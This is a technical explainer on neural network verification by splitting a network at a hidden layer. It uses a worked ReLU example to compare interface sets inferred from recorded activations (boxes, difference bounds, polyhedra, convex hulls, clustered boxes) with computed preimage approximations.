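# Inferring hidden-layer interface sets for neural network verification from recorded activations

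## Splitting a network at a hidden layer

In neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, researchers try to prove statements about every input a trained network may receive, whereas testing covers only selected inputs. A typical statement is that a controller network recommends a certain action whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. Such proofs take more computation as networks grow, and one way to reduce it is to prove the statement in two parts. An engineer picks a hidden layer at which to cut the network and describes a set of values there, called an interface set. One proof shows that the layers before the cut always produce a value in the set, and a second shows that the layers after it behave correctly on every value in the set.

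It is less clear how to choose the set. Hidden values rarely have a meaning that a person could write down in advance, so researchers guess the set by running the network on many inputs, recording the values at the chosen layer, and generalizing from them. The guess may be wrong, and how much that matters depends on what verifiers can compute. Researchers who tried to guess facts about ordinary programs faced the same problem earlier.

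### A small ReLU network and its cut

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is on for an input if its output is greater than zero, and off if its output is zero. Verification is hard because neurons can switch between on and off as the input changes. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, and ordinary linear programming can handle it.

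Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their methods on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two output scores, and biases of zero throughout:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y1 = c − d, y2 = d − c

The network predicts the class with the higher score, and the property of interest is that y1 > y2. Since y1 − y2 = 2(c − d), the property holds exactly when c > d.

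Whether the property holds depends on the allowed inputs. Consider a narrow region, with x1 in [1, 3] and x2 in [−1, 0.4], and a wide region, with the same x1 but x2 in [−1, 1]. In both, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 are never negative, so the first layer's ReLUs change nothing, and substitution gives c = ReLU(0.3x1 − 0.7x2) and d = ReLU(−0.4x1 + 0.6x2). The worst corner of the narrow region is (1, 0.4), where c is 0.02 and d is 0, so the property holds throughout that region, but by a small margin. It fails on the wide region, where the input (1, 1) gives a = 0 and b = 2, hence c = 0 and d = 0.2, so y2 is 0.2 and exceeds y1, which is −0.2.

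Now suppose that someone has run the network on five inputs and kept the hidden values.

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (3, −0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.2) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.31 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0.3) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 0 |

All five inputs lie in both regions, and the network behaves correctly on all five. The table is therefore consistent with a region where the property holds and with one where it does not.

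Splitting the network means choosing a hidden layer, called the cut layer. The layers up to and including it form the prefix g, and the layers after it form the suffix h, so the whole network computes h(g(x)). If the cut layer is the first hidden layer, g maps (x1, x2) to (a, b), and h maps (a, b) to the two scores. If it is the second hidden layer, g outputs (c, d), and h performs only two subtractions.

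### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a network, an input region A described by formulas (here a box of permitted values) and a set B of required outputs. It tries to prove that every input in A leads to an output in B. *Learning to Split* (2025) frames the same problem as a search for an input in the region whose output shows some undesirable behavior. Such an input is a counterexample that disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

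In practice, a verifier may also return no answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification tools, in which each problem instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

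A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if it always reaches an answer given unlimited time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a tool whose developers claim both properties for ReLU networks. But a complete verifier may take too long to be practical. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, that a network with n neurons has up to 2^n combinations of on and off neurons, and that realistic image networks can have tens of thousands of neurons.

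### Why computed bounds can be too loose

Verifiers try to avoid going through those combinations by first computing an over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain every value that can occur and usually some that cannot. If this set contains no bad output, the property holds.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest version. On the narrow region, a ranges over [0.6, 4] and b over [0, 3.4], and both ranges are exact. For the next layer, the method combines the smallest a with the largest b to get a minimum of 0.3 − 0.68 = −0.38 for 0.5a − 0.2b, so c could be as low as 0 after the ReLU. The same combination gives −0.5a + 0.1b a maximum of 0.04, so d could be as high as 0.04. The resulting lower bound on y1 − y2 is −0.08. A verifier that relies on these intervals cannot prove the property, although it is true.

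The intervals do not capture the relationship between a and b. Only the input (1, 0.4) makes a equal to 0.6, and b is then 1.4. Only (3, 0.4) makes b equal to 3.4, and a is then 2.6. No input produces the pair (0.6, 3.4), but the box of intervals contains it, and the suffix gives the wrong answer on it.

One remedy is to keep more information about each neuron than its range. A verifier that bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the inputs would carry 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 through to c and find the minimum of 0.02. The answer is exact here because the first layer's ReLUs change nothing on this region; where a neuron can switch, the linear bounds are approximate too. The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. Interval arithmetic succeeds on the narrow region if one slices it along x1, but the slice starting at x1 = 1 must be thinner than 0.1.

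Duong and colleagues work through a similar example with four hidden neurons and a true property, that the first output always exceeds the second. Their verifier subtracts the upper bound of the second output from the lower bound of the first, and a positive result proves the property. The initial bounds gave −0.1663, and linear programming improved this to −0.0942. The verifier then split the problem into two cases, with one neuron either on or off. The off case gave 0.0001, which proved the property for that case. The on case gave −0.0941 and needed a further split.

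The 2026 competition offers a rough comparison of how well bounds work with and without splitting on larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which systematically splits hard cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, uses bounds from the same family without splitting. In the regular track, Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 1,982 proofs and SuperSimple with 544. The gap is much smaller for counterexamples, at 1,182 against 1,007. Some of the difference is unrelated to splitting, because the organizers count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24, but one would expect this pattern if loose bounds mainly hurt proofs.

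Splitting also does not always finish. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in that track. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, and 2,994 were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the classifiers, 14.33% of the questions were unresolved.

When a network is split in two, a loose set at the cut layer can make the proof fail. A verifier can compute a set there without any data, and that set is guaranteed to contain every value the prefix produces. For the narrow region, the box [0.6, 4] × [0, 3.4] is such a set, but it cannot be used in the proof because the suffix fails at one of its corners. The prefix really produces every recorded pair, so a set drawn closely around the recorded values may well avoid that corner, but it may also leave out values that occur on inputs nobody ran.

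### Guessing facts about programs

Software engineers have long faced this trade-off. An invariant is a property that holds whenever a program reaches a certain point, and checkers often need invariants that no programmer has written down. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that infers them from test runs. Daikon logs the values of variables at the entry and exit of each procedure and tests them for 75 kinds of property, such as a variable staying in a range or one variable never exceeding another. It reports the properties that held in every observation, leaving out those that are redundant or could easily have arisen by chance.

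The invariants are only "likely", as one of the paper's examples shows. Daikon reported that no element of a Java stack was ever null. The stack's code does not require this, but the test suite had never pushed a null. A test against coincidence does not catch this kind of error, because more runs of the same kind would make the false invariant look better supported.

The natural next step is to test the guesses with a checker that covers all executions. Ernst and colleagues report that the Java checker ESC/Java could prove over 95% of Daikon's invariants, and that Daikon had found over 90% of those needed for verification. We should not assume similar rates for hidden layers.

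A programmer chooses what a variable is for, and the code works because, for example, an index stays below the length of an array. But nobody designed the network to keep c at or above its smallest value in the table.

In all five rows of the table, d is 0 and c is at least 0.31, so we might guess that both hold throughout a region. Over the narrow region, the guess about d is true, but the guess about c is false because c drops to 0.02 at (1, 0.4). Over the wide region, both guesses are false.

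*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2001) presents a tool that uses a checker to select properties from a list of candidates. Houdini assumes all the candidates together and discards those that the checker refutes. Because the remaining candidates may have depended on a discarded one, it repeats the check until no more are refuted. Suppose the candidates for the narrow region are d = 0, c > 0 and c ≥ 0.31. The input (1, 0.4) eliminates c ≥ 0.31, and a second round confirms the other two. With n candidates, the process ends after at most n + 1 rounds (*Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*, 2017) and leaves the strongest combination that the list allows. Houdini does not generate new candidates, so if this combination is too weak to prove the property, the list must be extended.

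ICE, a later framework, turns the exchange into a learning problem. A learner with no information about the program proposes an invariant, and a teacher checks it and returns a counterexample if it fails. *LimICE* (2026), which applies the framework to loops, lists three kinds of counterexample. A positive counterexample is a state that the next proposal must include, a negative one is a state it must exclude, and an implication is a pair of states where including the first requires including the second.

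The pairs are needed because of loops. Consider a program that sets i to 0 and adds 2 while i is below 10. The statement "i is at most 10" holds in every state the program reaches, but a checker cannot confirm it one step at a time, because a state with i = 9 would satisfy it and lead to 11. An invariant is called inductive if every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another such state. The teacher has not determined whether 9 is reachable, so it can only return the pair 9 → 11, and the learner must choose whether to exclude 9 or include both. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (2022) adds these implications to the positive and negative states in the learner's sample. In the example above, a good learner would exclude 9 by adding that i is even.

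### One pass through the cut

A feed-forward network has no loop, so each input passes the cut layer once. A set at that layer therefore need not be inductive, meaning that the network need not map the set back into itself. That condition is often undefined anyway, since the layers on either side may have different numbers of neurons. The learning problem then has no implications, only positive and negative examples. The positive examples are cut-layer values that permitted inputs produce, and the negative ones are cut-layer values on which the suffix fails. An engineer who cuts at several layers must show that the network maps each set into the next, which takes a finite chain of separate proofs.

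The interface set must be an interpolant. In logic, an interpolant for an implication is a statement that follows from the premise, implies the conclusion, and uses only the vocabulary that the premise and conclusion share. When a network is cut in two, the premise describes the inputs and how the prefix maps them to cut-layer values, and the conclusion describes what the suffix does with those values. Only the cut-layer values appear in both, so the interpolant can describe only a set of those values.

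Gopinath and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks, using on/off patterns that they mine from recorded activations. They cite Daikon, Houdini and ICE among earlier work on inferring properties, and note that none of it had addressed neural networks. The programs in that literature tend to be small but full of loops and pointers, whereas networks have a simple structure and can be enormous. In the running example, one such pattern is that the neuron computing c is on and the neuron computing d is off. For any input that satisfies this pattern, y1 equals c and y2 equals −c, so y1 is greater. The calculation at the corner (1, 0.4) showed that every input in the narrow region satisfies the pattern. Together, these two facts prove the property.

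The second half of that proof does not depend on the input region, so it also holds for any other region with the same required outputs. Only the first half needs a new proof. No such proof exists for the wide region, because the input (1, 1) turns c off and d on.

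## What an interface set must satisfy

A two-part proof must establish containment and sufficiency. Containment means that g(x) lies in the interface set S for every input x in the region A. Sufficiency means that h(z) lies in the set B of required outputs for every z in S. Together they imply the property, because for any x in A, g(x) lies in S by containment, so h(g(x)), the network's output on x, lies in B by sufficiency.

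Each obligation limits S from one side. Write g(A) for the set of cut-layer values that inputs in A produce. Containment means that S includes all of g(A). The preimage of B under h, written h⁻¹(B), is the set of cut-layer values that the suffix maps into B, so these are the safe values. Sufficiency means that S includes nothing else. A valid interface set therefore satisfies

g(A) ⊆ S ⊆ h⁻¹(B).

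Such a set exists exactly when every value that occurs is safe, which is the property itself, so the choice of cut doesn't affect whether a valid set exists. If S = g(A), proving sufficiency is the original problem again, and if S = h⁻¹(B), proving containment is. The decomposition saves work only if some set between these two has a description simple enough to make both proofs easy.

When the running network is cut at (a, b), the safe values are exactly those with a > 0.4b. The property requires c > d. If a > 0.4b, then 0.5a − 0.2b is positive, so c is positive, and −0.5a + 0.1b is negative, so d is 0. If a ≤ 0.4b, then c is 0 and cannot exceed d.

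Over the narrow region, where x2 is at most 0.4, the values that occur fill a tilted rectangle with corners (2, 0), (4, 2), (2.6, 3.4) and (0.6, 1.4). The difference a − 0.4b is smallest at (0.6, 1.4), where it is 0.04, so the whole rectangle is safe. Over the wide region, where x2 is at most 1, the rectangle extends to (0, 2), which is unsafe.

### What recorded values leave open

The smallest box around the five recorded pairs has a in [1.3, 3.5] and b in [0, 2.8]. It passes sufficiency because a exceeds 0.4b even at the worst corner, (1.3, 2.8), where 0.4b is 1.12. Interval arithmetic is enough to prove this, since it gives c ≥ 0.09 and d = 0 over the whole box. A set like this one, which passes sufficiency and contains all the recorded pairs but has not been proved to contain the others, is an empirical interface.

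Containment fails on both regions. The input (1, 0.4) belongs to both and produces (0.6, 1.4), which is outside the box. The property is still true on the narrow region, but it is false on the wide one because of inputs such as (1, 1). The five samples, the box and the suffix proof are the same in both cases, so an engineer who had only these could not tell the two cases apart.

More samples would settle the question only if one of them fell where the network fails. In the wide region, the network fails in the wedge where x2 is at least 3/7 of x1, which covers slightly less than a tenth of the region's area. The engineer would learn no more from a million further inputs with x2 below 0.4 than from the first five.

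Even without containment, the suffix proof establishes the property for every input whose activations fall in the box, and a runtime monitor could recognize these inputs. Within the two regions, they are the inputs with x1 − x2 between 1.3 and 3.5 and x1 + x2 at most 2.8. They make up about 80% of the narrow region by area and 59% of the wide one. All the wide region's failures are in the other 41%.

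*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses suffix proofs when engineers enlarge the input region of a verified network. The earlier proof produced a set of values for each layer. If all inputs in the enlarged region still produce values inside one of these sets, the earlier proof covers the remaining layers.

### What recorded values can rule out

Recorded values cannot prove containment, but they can sometimes show that a search for an interface set will fail. Suppose the engineer chooses S from a template, a fixed family of shapes such as all boxes, and that the template is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any of its members is also a member. Boxes and convex sets both have this property. Then any recorded values have a smallest member containing them, which is the overlap of all the members that contain them.

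If the recorded values come from inputs in A, the smallest set in the template that contains them lies inside every valid interface of the template. A valid interface contains all of g(A), so it contains the recorded values. The smallest set is the intersection of all sets in the template that contain those values, so it lies inside each valid interface.

If the smallest set contains an unsafe value, so does every member of the template that could satisfy containment, and the template therefore has no valid interface. More data cannot change this, because extra points can only enlarge the smallest set.

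Two more runs on the narrow region, with inputs (1, 0.4) and (3, 0.4), show that no box at this cut can prove the property, even though it is true. Any box containing the pairs these runs produce also contains (0.6, 3.4), the unsafe corner that made the earlier box of intervals fail. The half-plane a > 0.4b can prove the property, and so can a box with added bounds on a − b.

No input produces (0.6, 3.4), so the test rules out boxes as a template but doesn't disprove the property. If the unsafe value had been recorded, the input that produced it would disprove the property, and no template could yield a proof.

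Sometimes even a convex set of arbitrary shape cannot serve as the interface. Let the prefix be the identity, g(x) = x, and let A consist of the two intervals [0, 0.2] and [1.8, 2]. Let h(z) = |z − 1|, which a ReLU layer can compute as ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(1 − z), and require the output to be at least 0.5. The smallest output on A is 0.8, so the property holds with a margin of 0.3. But any convex set that contains both intervals also contains 1, where the output is 0. Recording one value from each interval is enough to show that no convex interface exists. The union of [0, 0.5] and [1.5, 2] is a valid interface and contains every safe value between 0 and 2.

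However, the overlap of two sets that each consist of two intervals may consist of three, so this template is not closed under intersection and may have no smallest set containing the recorded values. For example, [0, 1] ∪ {2} and {0} ∪ [1, 2] both contain the recorded values 0, 1 and 2, but neither contains the other. If one fails the sufficiency check, the other may still pass. In the earlier example, one can avoid this problem by splitting A into its two intervals and giving each its own interface.

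The argument also holds only if every recorded input lies in A. The input (1, 0.9) is outside the narrow region and produces (0.1, 1.9), which is unsafe. If the data included this input, the test would wrongly reject every template, including the half-plane.

### Input regions and input classes

For the narrow region, containment is a mathematical claim. Four inequalities define the permitted inputs and the weights define g, so for any given S the claim is either true or false, even if a verifier cannot determine which. For many networks that take images as input, nobody can write down inequalities that define the permitted inputs.

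In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. One desired property was that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. We know the input class of images of roads bending right only through examples and human judgement, and there is no formula over pixel values that a verifier could use. The statement "every image of a road bending right produces a value in S" therefore has no formal version to prove.

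An engineer could replace the class with a region that is certain to include it, such as all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which would make containment a proper mathematical claim. But according to Cheng and colleagues, verifying over this region always produces counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without textures, and experts reject them.

They instead trained a second, small classifier to predict from the cut-layer values whether the road bends right. The sufficiency proof then has to cover only those values in S that this classifier accepts. The approach assumes, as they acknowledge, that a classifier with no errors on its training data also makes none on any other input. If the classifier rejects an image that does show a road bending right, the proof does not cover that image. For this case they weaken the conclusion to a statistical one that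 holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a road bending right and the classifier rejects it. They also require the network to behave safely on any training images that the classifier wrongly rejects. Applying this result would still require estimating γ from labelled images.

The experiment also assumed that new images would produce cut-layer activations inside S. The team built S from activations on the training data because a computed over-approximation at that layer can be too coarse to prove anything, so S is guaranteed to contain the values for those images only. They propose monitoring in operation whether new activations stay inside S. Under this assumption, they could prove that the network never suggests the far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight. They suspect that the network itself is at fault for the failed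 proof.

The smallest-set result does apply to input classes. It requires only that each recorded input belong to the class, which a person can judge image by image without defining the class. Recorded images can therefore rule out a template for "roads bending right", but they cannot show that an interface is valid, however many there are. A single mislabelled image would undermine the conclusion in the same way as the stray input above.

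### Choosing the cut layer

Cutting the network at its input or output does not simplify verification. At the input, the prefix does nothing, so S = A trivially satisfies containment, and proving sufficiency is the entire original problem. At the output, S = B trivially satisfies sufficiency, and the entire problem is proving containment. Moving the cut toward the output generally makes the suffix easier to verify and the prefix harder.

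In the running network this happens in a single step. At the first hidden layer, no box works for the narrow region. At the second, c stays between 0.02 and 1.6 and d is always 0, so a very thin box is a valid interface. Sufficiency follows directly from y1 − y2 = 2(c − d), which is at least 0.04. Almost all the work of the proof is now in the prefix, where containment requires showing that c never drops below 0.02 and that d stays at 0. Interval arithmetic failed to establish these bounds on the whole region.

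Whether a valid on/off pattern exists also depends on where the network is cut. In the five recorded pairs, a is always on and b is off once, so the smallest first-layer pattern containing them requires a to be on and leaves b free. That pattern includes (0.1, 1), which is unsafe, so no pattern at that layer is valid for a region containing the five inputs. The earlier proof of the property used a second-layer pattern, with c on and d off.

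For larger networks, advice on where to cut is mostly practical. Gopinath and colleagues say the choice of layer is key and warn that a pattern too close to the output may group together every way of reaching the desired answer, and so reveal little. This is a drawback when explaining a network but may not be one in a proof. They tested decomposition on a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They extracted patterns at every layer and, for each of three properties, chose the pattern that covered the most recorded inputs in the region, which came from the fifth layer each time. For one property, the two proofs took 7 minutes in total, compared with about 31 minutes for a direct proof. These results are encouraging, but three properties of one network are too few to establish a general rule.

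Input classes are harder to recognize at late layers. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to detect other road users in adjacent lanes from values near the output, and it did little better than chance. They suggest that a network trained to output a waypoint discards information it does not need for the waypoint. A late cut may therefore make sufficiency easy to check but make it impossible to tell, at that layer, which inputs the property is about.

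Early layers can be very wide. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) examines a convolutional network that takes 32 × 32 pixel images and has 28,800 activations in its first layer. An interface at that layer has to describe a set in 28,800 dimensions, and the suffix must behave correctly on the whole set.

### Computing the safe values

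One can also work backward from B, rather than start from recorded values and hope that the values around them are safe. The suffix is a network, so methods that compute preimages of networks apply to it directly. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) covers exact computation for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, and also discusses combining forward and backward computation. But exact preimages are #P-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula (*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, 2026), so in practice one has to approximate them.

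An approximation used as an interface set must lie inside the preimage, because a single unsafe value breaks sufficiency. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works within a bounded box of values and computes such sets, called under-approximations, as well as over-approximations.

1. For each required inequality on the outputs, the method computes a linear function that is never greater than the true quantity anywhere in the box.
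2. Wherever all these linear functions are at least zero, the inequalities must hold. This gives a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, that contains only safe values.
3. If the polytope is too small, the method splits the box in two, either along one coordinate or according to whether some neuron is on or off. It then computes a polytope for each part and takes the union.

The method uses random samples to estimate volumes, decide which part to split next and tune the linear functions. The guarantee does not depend on the samples, because the linear bounds hold at every point of the box. It does not depend on recorded activations either. An engineer might use them to choose the box, but a poor choice could only leave out values and could not let in unsafe ones.

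In the running network, interval arithmetic gives a box for the narrow region at the first layer, with a in [0.6, 4] and b in [0, 3.4]. A valid lower bound for c is 0.5a − 0.2b. For d, the weighted sum −0.5a + 0.1b ranges from −2 to 0.04, and the usual upper bound is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at those two ends. Together, these bounds guarantee the property wherever a is at least about 0.396b + 0.077. This region covers almost 99% of the safe values in the box by area, but it misses (0.6, 1.4), which the prefix produces, so containment fails. Splitting on whether d is on or off fixes this. Where d is off, the bound on d is exact and the method finds a ≥ 0.4b, which only needs its boundary removed because the scores tie there. Where d is on, no value is safe.

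Zhang and colleagues stopped refining on their smaller tasks once the polytopes covered 90% of the preimage. By that standard, the first attempt above would have been good enough without the split. Volume is a sensible target for estimating how often a network behaves well, but an interface has to cover the particular values that occur, and these may occupy a thin part of the space. A better stopping rule here would be to test containment and refine where it fails.

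PREMAP is much faster than exact computation. For a parking task, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, the exact method took 3,175 seconds on average, while PREMAP took 1.1 seconds to cover about 94% of the preimage. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and PREMAP averaged 10.8.

Approximation is harder in higher dimensions, especially under-approximation. Björklund and colleagues extended the method and tested it on a convolutional classifier of traffic signs, letting a patch of 9 to 36 pixels take any values. Within ten minutes, their version reached its target on 94% of over-approximations but only 70% of under-approximations, partly because the full set of possible patches was often already a close enough over-approximation. Even 36 pixels are few compared with the width of many hidden layers.

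Over-approximations can help indirectly, because any S disjoint from a set containing every unsafe value is sufficient. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) describes a method for over-approximating preimages. The amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth if the method refines the bounds at every layer. The paper suggests using the output constraints only in layers near the output, and a short suffix would contain only such layers.

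A computed safe set comes with a proof of sufficiency, but containment must still be proved, which can be hard when the set has a complicated shape. For one controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes to cover 75% of the preimage. To prove containment in such a union, a verifier must show that no permitted input produces a value outside all 677. Containment in a box around recorded values is much simpler to check, although the prefix may produce values outside the box.

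## Sets built from recorded activation values

The simplest set to build from recorded activations is a box, but no box at the first hidden layer can prove the property on the narrow region. More precise shapes can prove it, but they take more computation to build and use. Because they fit the recordings more closely, they also leave out more unrecorded values.

Suppose the cut layer has n neurons and an engineer has recorded its values on m permitted inputs. The table lists the computational resources each construction needs, up to constant factors. Every set in the table contains all m recordings.

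| Set | Building it | Testing one value | In the suffix proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | mn | n | bounds on n unknowns |
| Box with differences of adjacent neurons | mn | n | 2(n − 1) more inequalities |
| Octagon (sums and differences of all pairs) | mn² | n² | 2n(n − 1) more inequalities |
| Polyhedron with q chosen directions | mnq | nq | q inequalities |
| Convex hull, kept as a list of points | storing mn numbers | a linear program with m unknowns | m more unknowns and n + 1 equations |
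| k boxes around clusters | clustering, then mn | kn | k separate proofs, or k binary unknowns |

### Minimum and maximum of each neuron

For each neuron j, the engineer takes the smallest recorded value Lj and the largest, Uj. The box is

S = {z : Lj ≤ zj ≤ Uj for every neuron j}.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build such boxes to detect inputs unlike the training data. A program can build the boxes by processing one recording at a time and then discarding it, so the memory needed does not grow with the data. In the paper, building boxes for four layers from 60,000 images of handwritten digits took about 8 seconds on a laptop, not counting the clustering described below.

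In a suffix proof, the box supplies a lower and an upper bound for each cut-layer value. The rest of the proof can be a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Consider a later neuron with output v = ReLU(u), where u lies between a negative number l and a positive number r. The program adds a binary unknown s and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ r·s, v ≤ u − l·(1 − s).

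Setting s to 1 forces v = u, and setting it to 0 forces v = 0, so the encoding is exact. A solver then minimizes y1 − y2, and a positive minimum proves sufficiency. If the bounds on u rule out a sign change, the neuron needs no binary variable, so tighter sets also tend to make the program smaller.

On the narrow region, even this exact encoding does not rescue the exact box, because the unsafe corner (0.6, 3.4) really is in it.

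### Bounds on differences

To remove the corner, the engineer can also record the difference zj − zi between the values of neurons i and j, and add its smallest and largest recorded values as bounds.

In the example network, b − a equals 2·x2 throughout the narrow region, so it never exceeds 0.8. Adding b − a ≤ 0.8 to the exact box excludes (0.6, 3.4), where the difference is 2.8. The proof now succeeds because b ≤ a + 0.8 implies 0.4b ≤ 0.4a + 0.32, which is less than a whenever a ≥ 0.6. At a = 0.6, the bound on 0.4b is 0.56.

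The new inequality also simplifies the program. Over the box alone, both neurons of the second layer can be on or off. With the inequality added, 0.5a − 0.2b is at least 0.02 and −0.5a + 0.1b is at most −0.16. The neuron computing c is then always on and the one computing d is always off, so no binary unknowns remain. The minimum of y1 − y2 is 0.04, which is the true worst case on the region.

Recordings alone would have given the same bound. The largest difference in the five original runs is 0.6, and the runs on (1, 0.4) and (3, 0.4) raise it to 0.8. Those two runs also rule out every box at this layer, and the bound they give is the constraint that repairs the box.

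A layer of two neurons has only one pair to consider, but a layer of 40 has 780. Bounding only the 39 differences between adjacent neurons is a compromise that takes less computation. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, and shuffling them changes nothing about the network except which pairs are adjacent, so there is no reason to expect the useful pairs to be among the 39.

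### Template polyhedra

Boxes and difference bounds are special cases of a more general construction. The engineer chooses q directions w1, …, wq in advance, each a list of n weights, and computes the largest recorded value of each weighted sum. The set is

S = {z : wi · z ≤ the largest recorded wi · z, for every i}.

A box uses the directions +zj and −zj. An octagon adds the sums and differences of all pairs of neurons, which means 3,120 more inequalities for 40 neurons.

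Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons with boxes for detecting unfamiliar images. Boxes at four layers detected more of them than octagons at one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also chose boxes over zonotopes and general polyhedra, partly because a monitor must test every input quickly. An engineer who intends to prove containment needs no monitor, and so can use shapes that would be too slow for one. The proof runs once, before the network is in use, and a solver can handle a few thousand linear inequalities without much difficulty.

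The weights of the suffix are a guide to which directions to use. In the running example, the safe values are those with a > 0.4b, and the smallest value of a − 0.4b in the five recordings is 0.62. The half-plane a − 0.4b ≥ 0.62 therefore contains all five recordings and passes sufficiency, as would the half-plane built from any recordings on which the network behaves correctly. Sufficiency is trivial because the direction matches the property so well, so the whole difficulty is in containment. Containment fails here because a − 0.4b is only 0.04 at (0.6, 1.4).

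### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing the recordings. If z(1), …, z(m) are the recorded values, it consists of all their weighted averages:

S = {λ1·z(1) + … + λm·z(m) : every λi ≥ 0 and λ1 + … + λm = 1}.

No template polyhedron can be tighter, whatever its directions, since each one is convex and contains the recordings.

With two neurons, one can draw the convex hull of the recorded activations and list its edges, but the number of flat faces can grow very quickly as neurons are added. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, therefore rejected the standard QuickHull algorithm, whose running time grows like m^⌊n/2⌋ for m recordings of n neurons. For 1,000 recordings of a 40-neuron layer, this term is 10⁶⁰.

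A linear program can test whether a value z lies in the hull without computing the faces. It looks for weights λ1, …, λm that satisfy the conditions above and make the weighted average of the recordings equal z. The program has m unknowns and n + 1 equations, and solvers handle it well even for thousands of recordings. If no such weights exist, the solver can return a direction in which z lies beyond every recording. For (0.6, 3.4), one such direction is b − a, which equals 2.8 at this point and at most 0.6 at the five recordings. If a proof fails at some value, an engineer could test that value and, if it lies outside the hull, add the returned direction to the template, which makes the set more precise only where the proof requires it.

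The suffix proof can use the same weights by treating λ1, …, λm as additional unknowns and defining the cut-layer values as the weighted average. The weights need not be whole numbers, so they add no cases to split. Containment is harder to prove because there is no list of inequalities to check one by one. A verifier would have to show that suitable weights exist for every permitted input.

The hull's precision also reduces its coverage. For the five recordings, the box has an area of 6.16, the box with difference bounds 4.63 and the hull 3.00. All three pass sufficiency. If inputs are spread evenly over the narrow region, the box covers 80% of them, the box with difference bounds 78% and the hull 54%. The difference bounds mostly remove values that the prefix never produces in that region, but the hull removes many that it does produce. In high dimensions, the hull misses almost every new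 point (*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021)). However, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found most test samples inside the hull after an autoencoder had compressed the activations to a few dimensions (*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*).

### Boxes around clusters

All the sets so far are convex, so they fill in the space between separate groups of recordings. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by grouping the recordings first and drawing one box per group:

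S = Box(C1) ∪ … ∪ Box(Ck), where C1, …, Ck are the clusters.

They use k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and increase k until the fit improves by less than a chosen threshold. Clustering takes up most of the running time, and took 159 seconds for the handwritten digits.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a small network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1, producing the pairs (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It wrongly assigns two others to the same class, producing (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct pairs contains both wrong ones. Clustering the correct pairs into the lower two and the upper two gives two boxes that contain neither. A bound on the difference between the two values would also exclude the wrong pairs, because the difference is at least 0.016 in every correct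 pair and only 0.008 in the wrong ones.

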